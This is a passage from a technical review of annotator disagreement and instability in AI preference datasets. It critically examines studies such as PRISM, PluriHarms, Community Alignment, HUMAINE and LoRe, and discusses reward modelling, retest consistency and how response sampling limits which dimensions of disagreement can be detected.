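Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, since factors such as style and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of the cases. But they classified pairs of responses rather than raters, and didn't test whether a rater who once chose the shorter response tended to do so again. Separate causes can also form a single dimension, as length and warmth did for the four invented raters.

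The raters' level of expertise doesn't explain most of the splits either. Jha found that the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that raters within a group don't vary. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts were unanimous and so were the crowd workers, the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This could arise by chance, without a lasting difference between experts and crowd workers. Ignoring ties, four identical raters who each favour the same response with probability 82% would produce about the same rate.

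### Three parts of the variation

Let rater *i*'s score gap on pair *j* at time *t* be

$$g_{ijt} = m_j + \boldsymbol\beta_j\cdot(\boldsymbol\theta_i-\bar{\boldsymbol\theta}) + \delta_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here *m*ⱼ is the average gap across raters. The next term contains the dimensions of disagreement, which are lasting differences that carry over from pair to pair. The term δᵢⱼ is specific to one rater and one pair. For example, a rater might always reject a particular recipe because it once made them ill, which would not help predict their other choices. The last term, ε, is instability, or whatever changes when the same rater judges the same pair again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model, with separate terms for a rater's general tendencies, their interpretation of one item, and passing influences such as fatigue.

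When the same rater judges the same pair again, only ε changes, so repeated labels reveal it. Separating the rater's lasting tastes from δ also requires labels on related pairs, because only lasting tastes help predict the rater's other choices.

Most studies have neither kind of data. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether AI answers to medical questions met set criteria. The doctor's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance and the criterion for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as doctors' differing reactions to particular cases plus instability.

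The remainder must also include differences between cases that all doctors recognise, because the model has no term for the case. Two doctors grading the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. The variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. That leaves a little under 60% of the variance for doctors' reactions to particular cases and for instability, and single judgements can't separate the two.

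The 2.4% measures only how lenient a doctor is overall, so it is weak evidence about the number of dimensions. Among the four invented raters, Ruth likes long answers and Paul likes short ones. If responses appear in random order, both choose the first response half the time, so a model with one number per rater gives them the same number and their opposite tastes are counted in the remainder.

Chew and colleagues also found a small rater effect, in a task where four people judged whether one sentence followed from another. They measured how often labels departed from the consensus. On the logistic scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between raters and 0.22 between labelling trials. The estimate for raters is rough because there were only four of them.

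### Asking the same rater again

Few studies have asked the same people to judge the same response pairs twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to one of their own earlier questions, one written with stored facts about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a second judgment of "about the same" counts as a change.

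Raters who pick a given response 80% of the time would repeat their choice at exactly this 68% rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the rate also held for pairs that divide a population evenly, two different raters would disagree 50% of the time, while one rater's two answers would differ 32% of the time. The gap between these rates is twice the variance between raters, so that variance would be 0.09. The total variance in choices would be 0.25, so lasting tastes and pair-specific differences would together account for 36% of it, and instability for the other 64%.

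Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, collected many more repeats, though on a moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to these six differed from the person's usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often for choices with more trade-offs.

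Some of the change seems to have been systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Many participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the study went on. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, but the choices alone can't show which. Participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable were also harder to predict, and models trained on their choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group.

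### Do annotations express preferences at all?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many raters have no preference to report. It builds on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people answer the same political question almost at random when asked again months later. The paper calls such answers non-attitudes. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Measurement artefacts arise when someone misunderstands the task or doesn't read the response. The remaining answers are genuine preferences, some of them still unsettled.

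To tell these apart, they propose four consistency checks. A rater should give similar answers to the same item at different times, to the same request in different words, to the same pair in either order, and to different items that involve the same value. For a set *X* of repeated items, rater *a*'s consistency over time is the share of answers that stay the same:

$$\text{Temp}_a=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,t_1)=r_a(x,t_2)\big]$$

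On binary questions, a repeat-agreement rate near 0.5 suggests that the rater is guessing. On 100-point scales, repeated ratings within 15 points of each other count as the same. No consistency check can detect that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would look perfectly self-consistent, and their ratings could produce a dimension of disagreement even if they differ only about the meaning of the word.

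Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM. In 136 of 683 cases where a rater had scored very similar exchanges twice, the scores were at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, so in the other 71 the rater may have liked one response more. The researchers then examined 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model, where scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

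The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The classification also relies on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. For example, they saw no reason for anyone to change their mind about a greeting. But PRISM raters could score up to four responses side by side, so a rater might give the same greeting 100 next to worse replies and 10 next to better ones without changing how they rank the replies.

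The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning. On these three, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The first version's average score was 15 points higher, so raters as a group may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't. The researchers judged one prompt to be clearly worse in each of the other four pairs, and 8% of raters scored it more than 15 points lower than the other prompt.

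### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points. For this analysis, they sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

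$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for random prompts scored by the same rater}}$$

The 13 points are the difference in harm ratings between the more consistent half of raters, who gave higher ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only half as much, about 6.6 points. To study majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Their detailed results list 17 prompts whose labels flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%, and showing how many flips are due to chance would require a comparison with random halves.

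A bigger problem is that this measure doesn't use repeated ratings. Suppose one rater gives 20 to a question about the history of poisons and 90 to a request for a recipe, while another gives both 80. The first rater's scores vary more within the theme, but both raters might give the same scores if asked again. The stricter raters may look more consistent because they object to whole topics, while others judge each prompt separately. That would be a lasting difference between raters, and removing the "inconsistent" half would delete it from the data.

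The measure varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008), and demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it. This makes it difficult to screen out unreliable raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

### More than one acceptable response

Raters who find both responses good enough may split when they have to choose one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 Malaysian participants. The researchers based the prompts on Malaysian online discussions about topics such as religion, language and work, and had three language models each write one response to every prompt. Three randomly assigned participants judged the responses to each prompt. They could accept any number of responses and gave a reason for each decision. The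 final data had 107 prompts and 963 judgements.

On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the approval of two or more participants. Choosing a single winner on these prompts would discard at least one response with majority support. Chua and colleagues use the year of Malaysia's independence as an example. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so people can reasonably accept either answer.

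The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. If every judgement were an independent random draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence that the judgements were not random. On a prompt about a village proverb, for instance, participants accepted a second response because it treated the proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult.

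Accepting several responses isn't itself a disagreement. Two people who accept the same two responses may prefer different ones, or may have no preference between them. The participants also differed in leniency, with each accepting an average of between 1.33 and 2.69 of the three responses. This difference can't be measured from preference pairs.

### Plural values or missing preferences

Zhang et al. and Chua et al. interpret much disagreement as a difference in values or taste, which majority voting erases. Ghafouri et al. reply that methods for representing many preferences depend on the assumption that those preferences exist. Collecting more labels won't help if the raters had no opinion, and errors that depend on wording may not average out.

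*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) presents evidence that raters don't disagree simply because they misread the text. It uses online posts that three raters each labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, marking the words that justified their label. When two raters disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they had usually marked many of the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. Without repeated labels from the same raters, though, we can't tell whether they would apply the same thresholds a week later.

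*PluriHarms* found that predictions tailored to each person were more accurate than predictions from the consensus. This is stronger evidence for lasting differences, because a personalised model could learn nothing from purely random answers. But such a model could learn that someone is strict in general, or interprets "harmful" in an unusual way, without learning anything about their values.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) concludes instead that people construct preferences during the labeling task. Fifty people chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as if the participant had chosen it. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some gave reasons for liking the response they had rejected. However, the page showed only one response, so the experiment mostly tests memory for a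 text. Someone who missed the swap might still make the same choice if they saw both responses again.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that someone who chooses a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning. The dispute is mainly about how often raters have no preference at all. Raters can have lasting tastes and still give many unstable answers, and the small retest suggests that instability accounts for a large part of the variation.

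Better evidence would be cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If several raters judged the same repeated pairs, researchers could measure instability directly, then use each rater's other choices to separate lasting preferences from reactions to a single pair.

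## How the responses and questions limit the dimensions that can be found

Collecting more labels from each rater can't reveal a preference for a quality on which the paired responses never differ. Suppose the two responses in every pair are equally long and warm. Ruth, who likes long, warm answers, and Paul, who likes short, cool ones, would then make the same choices apart from noise. In the ideal-point model, raters' score gaps differ by β·(θᵢ − θ̄), so a coordinate where β is zero for every pair has no effect on the data, however far apart the raters are on it. Legislative leaders can similarly hide a disagreement by keeping certain bills from a vote.

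Small differences between responses are nearly as uninformative as none. If paired responses differ in length by a tenth of a unit instead of a whole unit, the standard error of a rater's weight for length is ten times as large, and the rater needs to judge a hundred times as many pairs for the estimate to be equally precise.

### Features that vary together

A dimension can also disappear when two features always change together. In the earlier variation on the four invented raters, Omar likes long answers but dislikes warm ones, which creates a second dimension. Suppose that whenever a response is one unit longer, it is also one unit warmer. The score gaps in favour of the longer, warmer response are then 3 for Ruth, 0.5 for Omar, −1.5 for Ines and −3 for Paul, and every other pair multiplies all four numbers by the same factor. The data have only one dimension, although the raters differ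 along two. Adding pairs in which the longer response is cooler restores the second dimension.

For a reward model to learn the effect of each feature separately, every combination of features must have some chance of appearing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this condition latent positivity. In their example, complete answers are seldom short, so few pairs show whether a rater cares about completeness or brevity. A strong correlation between features has a milder effect than a perfect one, but it still makes their weights harder to estimate. If the differences in two features have a correlation of 0.6, a rater must judge about one and a half times as many pairs to get weights as precise as with uncorrelated differences, and at 0.9 more than five times as many.

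Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each response has scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated choices with a rule that gave truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and instruction-following 3/4. They trained reward models on sets of pairs that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. On new pairs like those in training, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

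All the simulated choices follow one rule, so the experiment contains no disagreement. But it shows a weakness of cross-validation, the usual way to choose the number of dimensions. Held-out pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs and have the same correlations between features. A model that merges two tastes into one therefore predicts the held-out choices almost as well as a model that separates them.

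The problem gets worse when raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM, because their preferences may then correlate with the topics they ask about. To study such cases, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset with two kinds of prompt, ordinary requests for help and attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. Simulated raters judged responses for either helpfulness or harmlessness. When the helpfulness raters saw only the first kind of prompt and the harmlessness raters only the second, all three reward models learned to predict those choices well. But their accuracy was just under 55% when predicting a rater's choices on the other kind of prompt. This accuracy improved as the training data included more raters who had seen both kinds.

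### A survey with responses at opposite poles

Most preference datasets rely on language models for the variation between responses. In the study behind the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues ask whether the models' responses vary enough. They imagine two groups of users who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One group would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and the other would prefer a secular answer. If the model writes only secular answers, the users' choices can't show that the groups differ.

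The team tested this on two dimensions from political science, which Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived by factor analysis of the World Values Survey. People in many countries answer the survey's questions on topics such as the importance of God in their lives, their national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. The first dimension runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight and go with more acceptance of social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and go with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, which give priority to individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

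Before the main survey, the researchers ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It covered the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, individualism versus collectivism, and views on gender roles. Participants evaluated prepared responses and wrote their own, and the researchers classified the values these expressed. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions stood out most, so the researchers based 70% of the main survey's material on them.

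For that survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the same countries, 15,000 in all. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. For each prompt, they hand-picked three responses from a language model's output, one at each pole of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth response was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Each participant saw 20 random prompts in their own language (in India, either Hindi or English) and picked the best of the four responses to each.

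Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response counted as 1, the balanced response as 0.5, and the traditional or survival response as 0. A participant's score on each dimension was the average over the relevant prompts. In every country, scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell in each of the four quadrants. The countries looked much alike, even though Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are best known for separating countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because their prompts were about everyday matters, not God or abortion. Changing the questions therefore changed which differences were visible, although the value dimensions had the same names.

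The spread within countries is weaker evidence of lasting differences than it seems, because each score is based on very few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions together, or seven on each if they were equally common. The main analysis excluded choices of the default response, which made up 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India. That leaves roughly three to five choices per dimension. If people picked at random among the other three responses, their scores would also cluster around the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking whether a person's score on half the prompts predicts their score on the other half would separate lasting values from chance.

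The survey also can't be used to count the dimensions of disagreement, because the researchers chose two in advance. Each set of responses varied along one chosen value, so any other preference could appear only by accident. Even the two chosen values might form a single dimension of disagreement, if the same people prefer both traditional and survival answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two dimensions don't cover all variation in human values. They use these dimensions to support a negative result, reasoning that a preference dataset should at least make such broad differences learnable.

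### What the 41% figure measures

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models from 2025 or earlier and sampled 20 answers per prompt from each. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response that participants had seen and judged which was more secular-rational or more inclined to self-expression. It was right on 80–91% of the hand-labelled responses, depending on the language and the dimension.

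In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. The pattern was similar but weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For English, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the participants who scored at least as high on both. These made up 41% of the participants, which is why Zhang and colleagues say the models match only 41% of human preferences.

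But the 41% comes only from the choices in which participants rejected the default response, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked what the models wrote. In every country, participants chose the default response more often than the 25% expected from random choice among four options. Human and model scores also have different meanings, because a model gets a 1 for an answer that is even slightly more secular than the balanced response, whereas a person gets a 1 only for choosing the response at the pole.

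Chance alone could produce a similar number. If people chose at random on three prompts per dimension, 63% of them would score at least 0.5 on a given dimension and 40% would do so on both. This comparison is rough because the real cut-offs were the lowest model scores, not exactly 0.5. The similarity of the models' answers is a firmer finding because it doesn't depend on how consistent the participants were.

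### Asking one model for different responses

People who build preference datasets usually sample several answers to each prompt independently, using a temperature setting that controls how random the word choice is. Zhang and colleagues checked how often four answers sampled this way at a temperature of 1 included at least one that expressed a given value. On average across the models, only 15% of sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Changing the temperature did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

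The researchers then asked a model to write all four answers at once, telling it that they should "represent diverse values" but not which values. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional and 53% for survival answers. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With independent sampling, if each answer has a 4% chance of being traditional, four answers give 15% coverage, and it takes 23 to reach 60%.

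To test whether this matters for training, the team took the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations and prepared three sets of responses to each one: four independent answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four deliberately different answers from Llama. From each set, GPT-4o chose the response that best expressed a given value. The team trained models on these choices and measured how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers to express the value better than the original model's. A result of 50% means that training made no difference. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

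| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Deliberately different answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Llama's ordinary answers already lean secular-rational, so the training data had plenty of such responses, but the secular-rational row shows that the model learned almost nothing from them. If all four answers are about equally secular, the choice among them gives little information about whether the person prefers secular answers. A model can learn a preference only from responses that differ on it, and collecting answers from 21 models barely increased those differences.

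Results were similar for most other training methods and for a larger model, with some exceptions. Prompting the smaller model with ten examples of survival answers, without training it, worked no better with deliberately different responses than with PRISM's. The same judge labeled the data and graded the results, which is fair for comparing the three sets of responses. Each model learned from one perfectly one-sided rater, so the experiment measures whether a model can learn a taste, but not how many tastes people have.

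The Community Alignment dataset uses the new sampling method. The first set of answers in each conversation has three deliberately different responses and one default response, and later sets have four deliberately different ones. This makes it a better source than PRISM for finding disagreement about values, but a count of dimensions would partly reflect the kinds of variety Llama produces. The prompts also limit which dimensions can be found, because the researchers told Llama to avoid politics, human rights and mental health, among other topics, when generating the shared prompts. Raters could bring up politics in the prompts they wrote themselves, but other raters didn't judge the responses to those.

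### Factors in ratings

Some researchers ask people to rate several qualities of a response and then count how many of these qualities people distinguish. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this in a pilot study for HUMAINE, an evaluation framework from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. In the pilot, 514 Americans each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or a trip, using a different language model for each. They rated each experience on 30 metrics, including effectiveness, tone, clarity and transparency.

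Petrova and colleagues used factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many metrics by a few underlying factors. Four factors had eigenvalues above 1, meaning that each accounted for more variation than a single metric does. Fixed thresholds like this one gave the highest counts in the Belgian survey data. The four-factor model was more stable than models with three or five factors, which were unstable because they attributed more than 100% of some metrics' variation to the factors.

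They also tested a theory with five factors: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. Some of the estimated correlations between these factors exceeded 1, such as the 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but an estimate that corrects for measurement error can if two sets of metrics measure practically the same thing. People who found a model effective also said that it reasoned well.

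Petrova and colleagues settled on four measures: task performance and reasoning; interaction fluidity and adaptiveness; communication style; and trust, ethics and safety. They describe these as a balance between the evidence and useful conceptual distinctions. All four have high internal consistency, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.89 and 0.97, but that doesn't show that they are distinct. An alpha of 0.97 for eight metrics implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between them, and if metrics from different measures are also highly correlated, almost any eight would have a high alpha.

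Even a perfect factor analysis of these ratings would count the ways scores on the metrics vary together, rather than the dimensions along which raters disagree. Suppose all participants have identical tastes, but the models differ in reasoning and, independently, in tone. The ratings would have two factors even though the raters don't disagree. Now suppose some people want short answers and others want long ones, and everyone gives high marks on all 30 metrics to answers of the length they like. The ratings would have a single factor, overall approval, but the raters' one dimension of disagreement would be preferred length.

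Generous raters, who give everything high marks, also make all the metrics correlate. Each person in the pilot rated only their own conversations, but several people would have to rate the same ones to separate generosity and taste from real differences between the models' answers.

In HUMAINE's main study, 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain chatted with two models at once on a topic of their choice, then picked a winner or a tie overall and on each of the four measures. Only 10% of comparisons ended in a tie overall, but 65% did on the measure of trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues think that open conversations seldom bring out differences in safety. About 72% of the conversations were mainly requests for information. Even if people strongly disagreed about how a model should handle a dangerous request, this study would mostly record ties.

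The comparisons do show some disagreement between groups. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. But age is a trait of the raters, not a dimension of disagreement. The average scores of three age groups can differ along at most two dimensions, while people of the same age can disagree along many more. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, since many of the 28 models were too close to separate statistically.

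### Directions in which responses differ

Another approach looks for dimensions in the texts of the responses. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, use about 550,000 preference pairs, some with labels from people and some from a language model, and no rater identities. For each pair, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

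$$\mathbf{z}_j=\boldsymbol\phi(x_j,y_j^{+})-\boldsymbol\phi(x_j,y_j^{-})$$

Luo and colleagues then apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction gives a score for any response, so they treat each one as a separate reward model and call the set decomposed reward models. The number of directions equals the length of the embedding, which is 2,048 for one of their models and 4,096 for another. For a given model, any sufficiently large set of varied responses would produce the same number.

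The components hardly depend on what the raters chose. Principal component analysis uses the average of **z**ⱼ**z**ⱼᵀ over all pairs. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns **z**ⱼ into −**z**ⱼ, but

$$(-\mathbf{z}_j)(-\mathbf{z}_j)^{\top}=\mathbf{z}_j\mathbf{z}_j^{\top}$$

so the average stays the same. The method also subtracts the mean of the **z**ⱼ, and this is the only point at which the choices have any influence. The mean reflects what the chosen responses have in common, which is closer to shared taste than to disagreement. If all four invented raters were exact copies of Ruth and judged pairs that vary in accuracy, length and warmth, the analysis would find three components and the raters would have no dimensions of disagreement.

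Luo and colleagues argue mathematically that the components are linked to preferences, though they call the link approximate. They assume that the **z**ⱼ average zero, approximate the slope of the Bradley–Terry objective for small score gaps, and set it to zero. They conclude that the best preference direction **w** satisfies the equation for a principal component, **Σw** = (2λ/*c*)**w**, where **Σ** is the covariance matrix, λ is the positive strength of a penalty on large weights and *c* is a constant. But expanding the logistic curve gives *c* = −1/4, which makes the eigenvalue 2λ/*c* negative. A covariance matrix can't have a negative eigenvalue, so the only solution is **w** = 0. This makes sense, because if chosen and rejected responses don't differ on average, no linear score can do better than guessing.

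The components can still be useful for prediction. Luo and colleagues tested them on categories such as humour and scientific rigour, using five labelled examples per category to weight the first 100 components. With the smaller embedding model, accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary reward model. But 100 random directions reached 84.8% with the same weighting method, so most of the gain came from having many directions to choose from. Few components after the first 100 added anything. Researchers had defined the test categories, so the results don't show that people differ along these directions. Both the components and the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a model's activations need to be checked against the choices of identified raters.

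The largest differences between texts can be nearly irrelevant to what people disagree about. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) give the example of an opinion that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the view but barely changes the text. A standard embedding model gave the reversed text a similarity of 0.87 to the original, but gave a paraphrase that expressed the same view in different words only 0.82. Across 875 such cases, the same model rated the paraphrase closer to the original 48.3% of the time, and another popular model did so only 6.3% of the time.

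Blair and colleagues then used votes to find the relevant directions. Their data come from 11 online deliberations and surveys in which 1,462 people wrote their own opinions and voted on or rated other statements. For each topic, they learned a matrix **L** that reduces embeddings to *r* coordinates, and scored statement *x* for the writer of text *a* by

$$U(a,x)=-\|\mathbf{L}^{\top}\boldsymbol\psi(a)-\mathbf{L}^{\top}\boldsymbol\psi(x)\|^2$$

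where **ψ** is the embedding. This is an ideal-point model in which people's own words determine their positions. With 20 coordinates, it correctly predicted which of two statements a new participant would prefer 77.6% of the time, and it chose the paraphrase over the reversed text in 81.1% of the hard cases, although it had not trained on any of them. The embedding already contained the relevant information, but cosine similarity, the usual measure, mixed it with differences in wording.

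Accuracy rose with the number of coordinates and levelled off at 20. In an ideal-point model, this implies at most 20 dimensions of disagreement per topic, and the number may be much lower. A linear map may need several coordinates to capture a single stance expressed in many wordings, just as Barreto and colleagues' model needed at least 32 learned features for raters who differed on 13. The researchers tested no values between 10 and 20, and the curve is an average over topics as different as abortion and the minimum wage.

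### Dimensions named by a language model

Embedding directions have no names, so their meaning is hard to judge. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) instead start by asking a language model to write reasons for choosing each option in a series of pairs. The model groups these reasons into themes and turns the main themes into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two poles. A language-model judge then compares options on each dimension, a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores, and a regression finds the direction in embedding space that best predicts the scores.

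Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four domains. In the table, coverage is the share of variation between options' embeddings that the named dimensions capture. Independence is the share of each dimension's variation that the others can't predict, averaged across dimensions.

| Domain | Dimensions | Examples | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | Moral integrity, privacy | 15% | 0.88 |
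| Films | 10 | Emotional depth, suspense | 15% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 15 | Acidity, sweetness | 17% | 0.90 |
| Language-model responses | 15 | Conciseness, structure, clarity | 6% | 0.54 |

The researchers chose the numbers 10 and 15 rather than estimating them. For language-model responses, the other dimensions predict almost half of the variation in a typical dimension. Concise answers may also tend to be clear and well structured. If so, researchers would need specially written responses to find out which of these qualities a rater wants.

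In two experiments that tested the dimensions on people, 450 participants judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each made 20 choices, and Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate set of ten weights to each person. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This is good evidence that the language model's reasons include things that matter to people. The names contributed little to accuracy, though. Predictions based on the ten directions in which the texts varied most were about as accurate for films and only somewhat less accurate for dilemmas.

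The experiments measured how well ten weights predict each person's choices, not how the weights differ between people, and they didn't cover language-model responses. A language model asked why someone might choose a response will probably mention clarity whether or not people disagree about it. Everyone may want clear answers, just as all four invented raters want accurate ones.

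## Predicting identified annotators from a few dimensions

If raters have lasting differences in taste, a model given each rater's identity should predict new choices better than one that treats all raters alike. To test this, researchers fit a factorised reward model to some of each rater's choices, hold out the rest, and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response the rater picked in the held-out choices. The baseline is a single reward model trained on the same choices without the raters' identities. Only the gain over this baseline can be evidence of disagreement, because a model can also predict choices from tastes that all raters share.

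### LoRe on real and simulated raters

Bose and colleagues ran this test on three datasets. The shared reward used the same fixed embeddings as LoRe. Half the raters supplied the choices that trained both models. The other half were new to the models, and LoRe estimated their weights from only a few choices each. The table gives the average accuracy over both halves, from 20 runs with different random splits.

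| Dataset | Raters | Choices per training rater | Choices per new rater | Shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 | 100 | 50 | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 | 150 | 50 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | 1,286 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 2,000 simulated | 45 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, middle setting | 2,000 simulated | 45 | 9 | 87.5% | 94.1% |
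| PersonalLLM, least diverse | 2,000 simulated | 45 | 9 | 93.2% | 96.0% |

The simulated users of PersonalLLM, who weight the scores of ten reward models, are the easiest case. They always pick the best of eight responses over the worst, so their choices contain no noise, and they differ in the way LoRe assumes. In the most diverse setting, nearly every user follows just one of the ten models. Even there, the shared reward predicts 86.4% of choices correctly, presumably because the models usually agree on the best and worst responses. LoRe removes just over half of the remaining errors.

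Users in the least diverse setting, which Bose and colleagues call "near uniform", are far from giving all ten reward models equal weight. Their squared weights add up to 0.55 on average, about what an even split between two reward models would give.

On Reddit TL;DR, LoRe's advantage over the shared reward halved, from 5.6 points to 2.8, when each training rater supplied 150 choices instead of 100. The shared reward improved by 3.7 points and LoRe by 0.9. Each rater had about 2,000 choices available for training, and the experiment used less than a tenth of them. Training both models on all of these choices would show how much of the gap comes from personal taste and how much from training the shared reward on too little data.

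Twenty training raters are also a small sample of people. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on *m* training raters, with *n* choices each, can lie from its average loss in the whole population. With the loss scaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference for a given model is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

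Here *V*_within is the variance of the loss across one rater's choices, averaged over raters, and *V*_between is the variance of the average loss from rater to rater. Collecting more choices per rater reduces only the contribution of *V*_within to the bound. At a 5% risk of error, the bound for 20 raters can't fall below 0.12, however many choices they make, but for 643 raters it can fall to 0.004. The true error may be much smaller than the bound.

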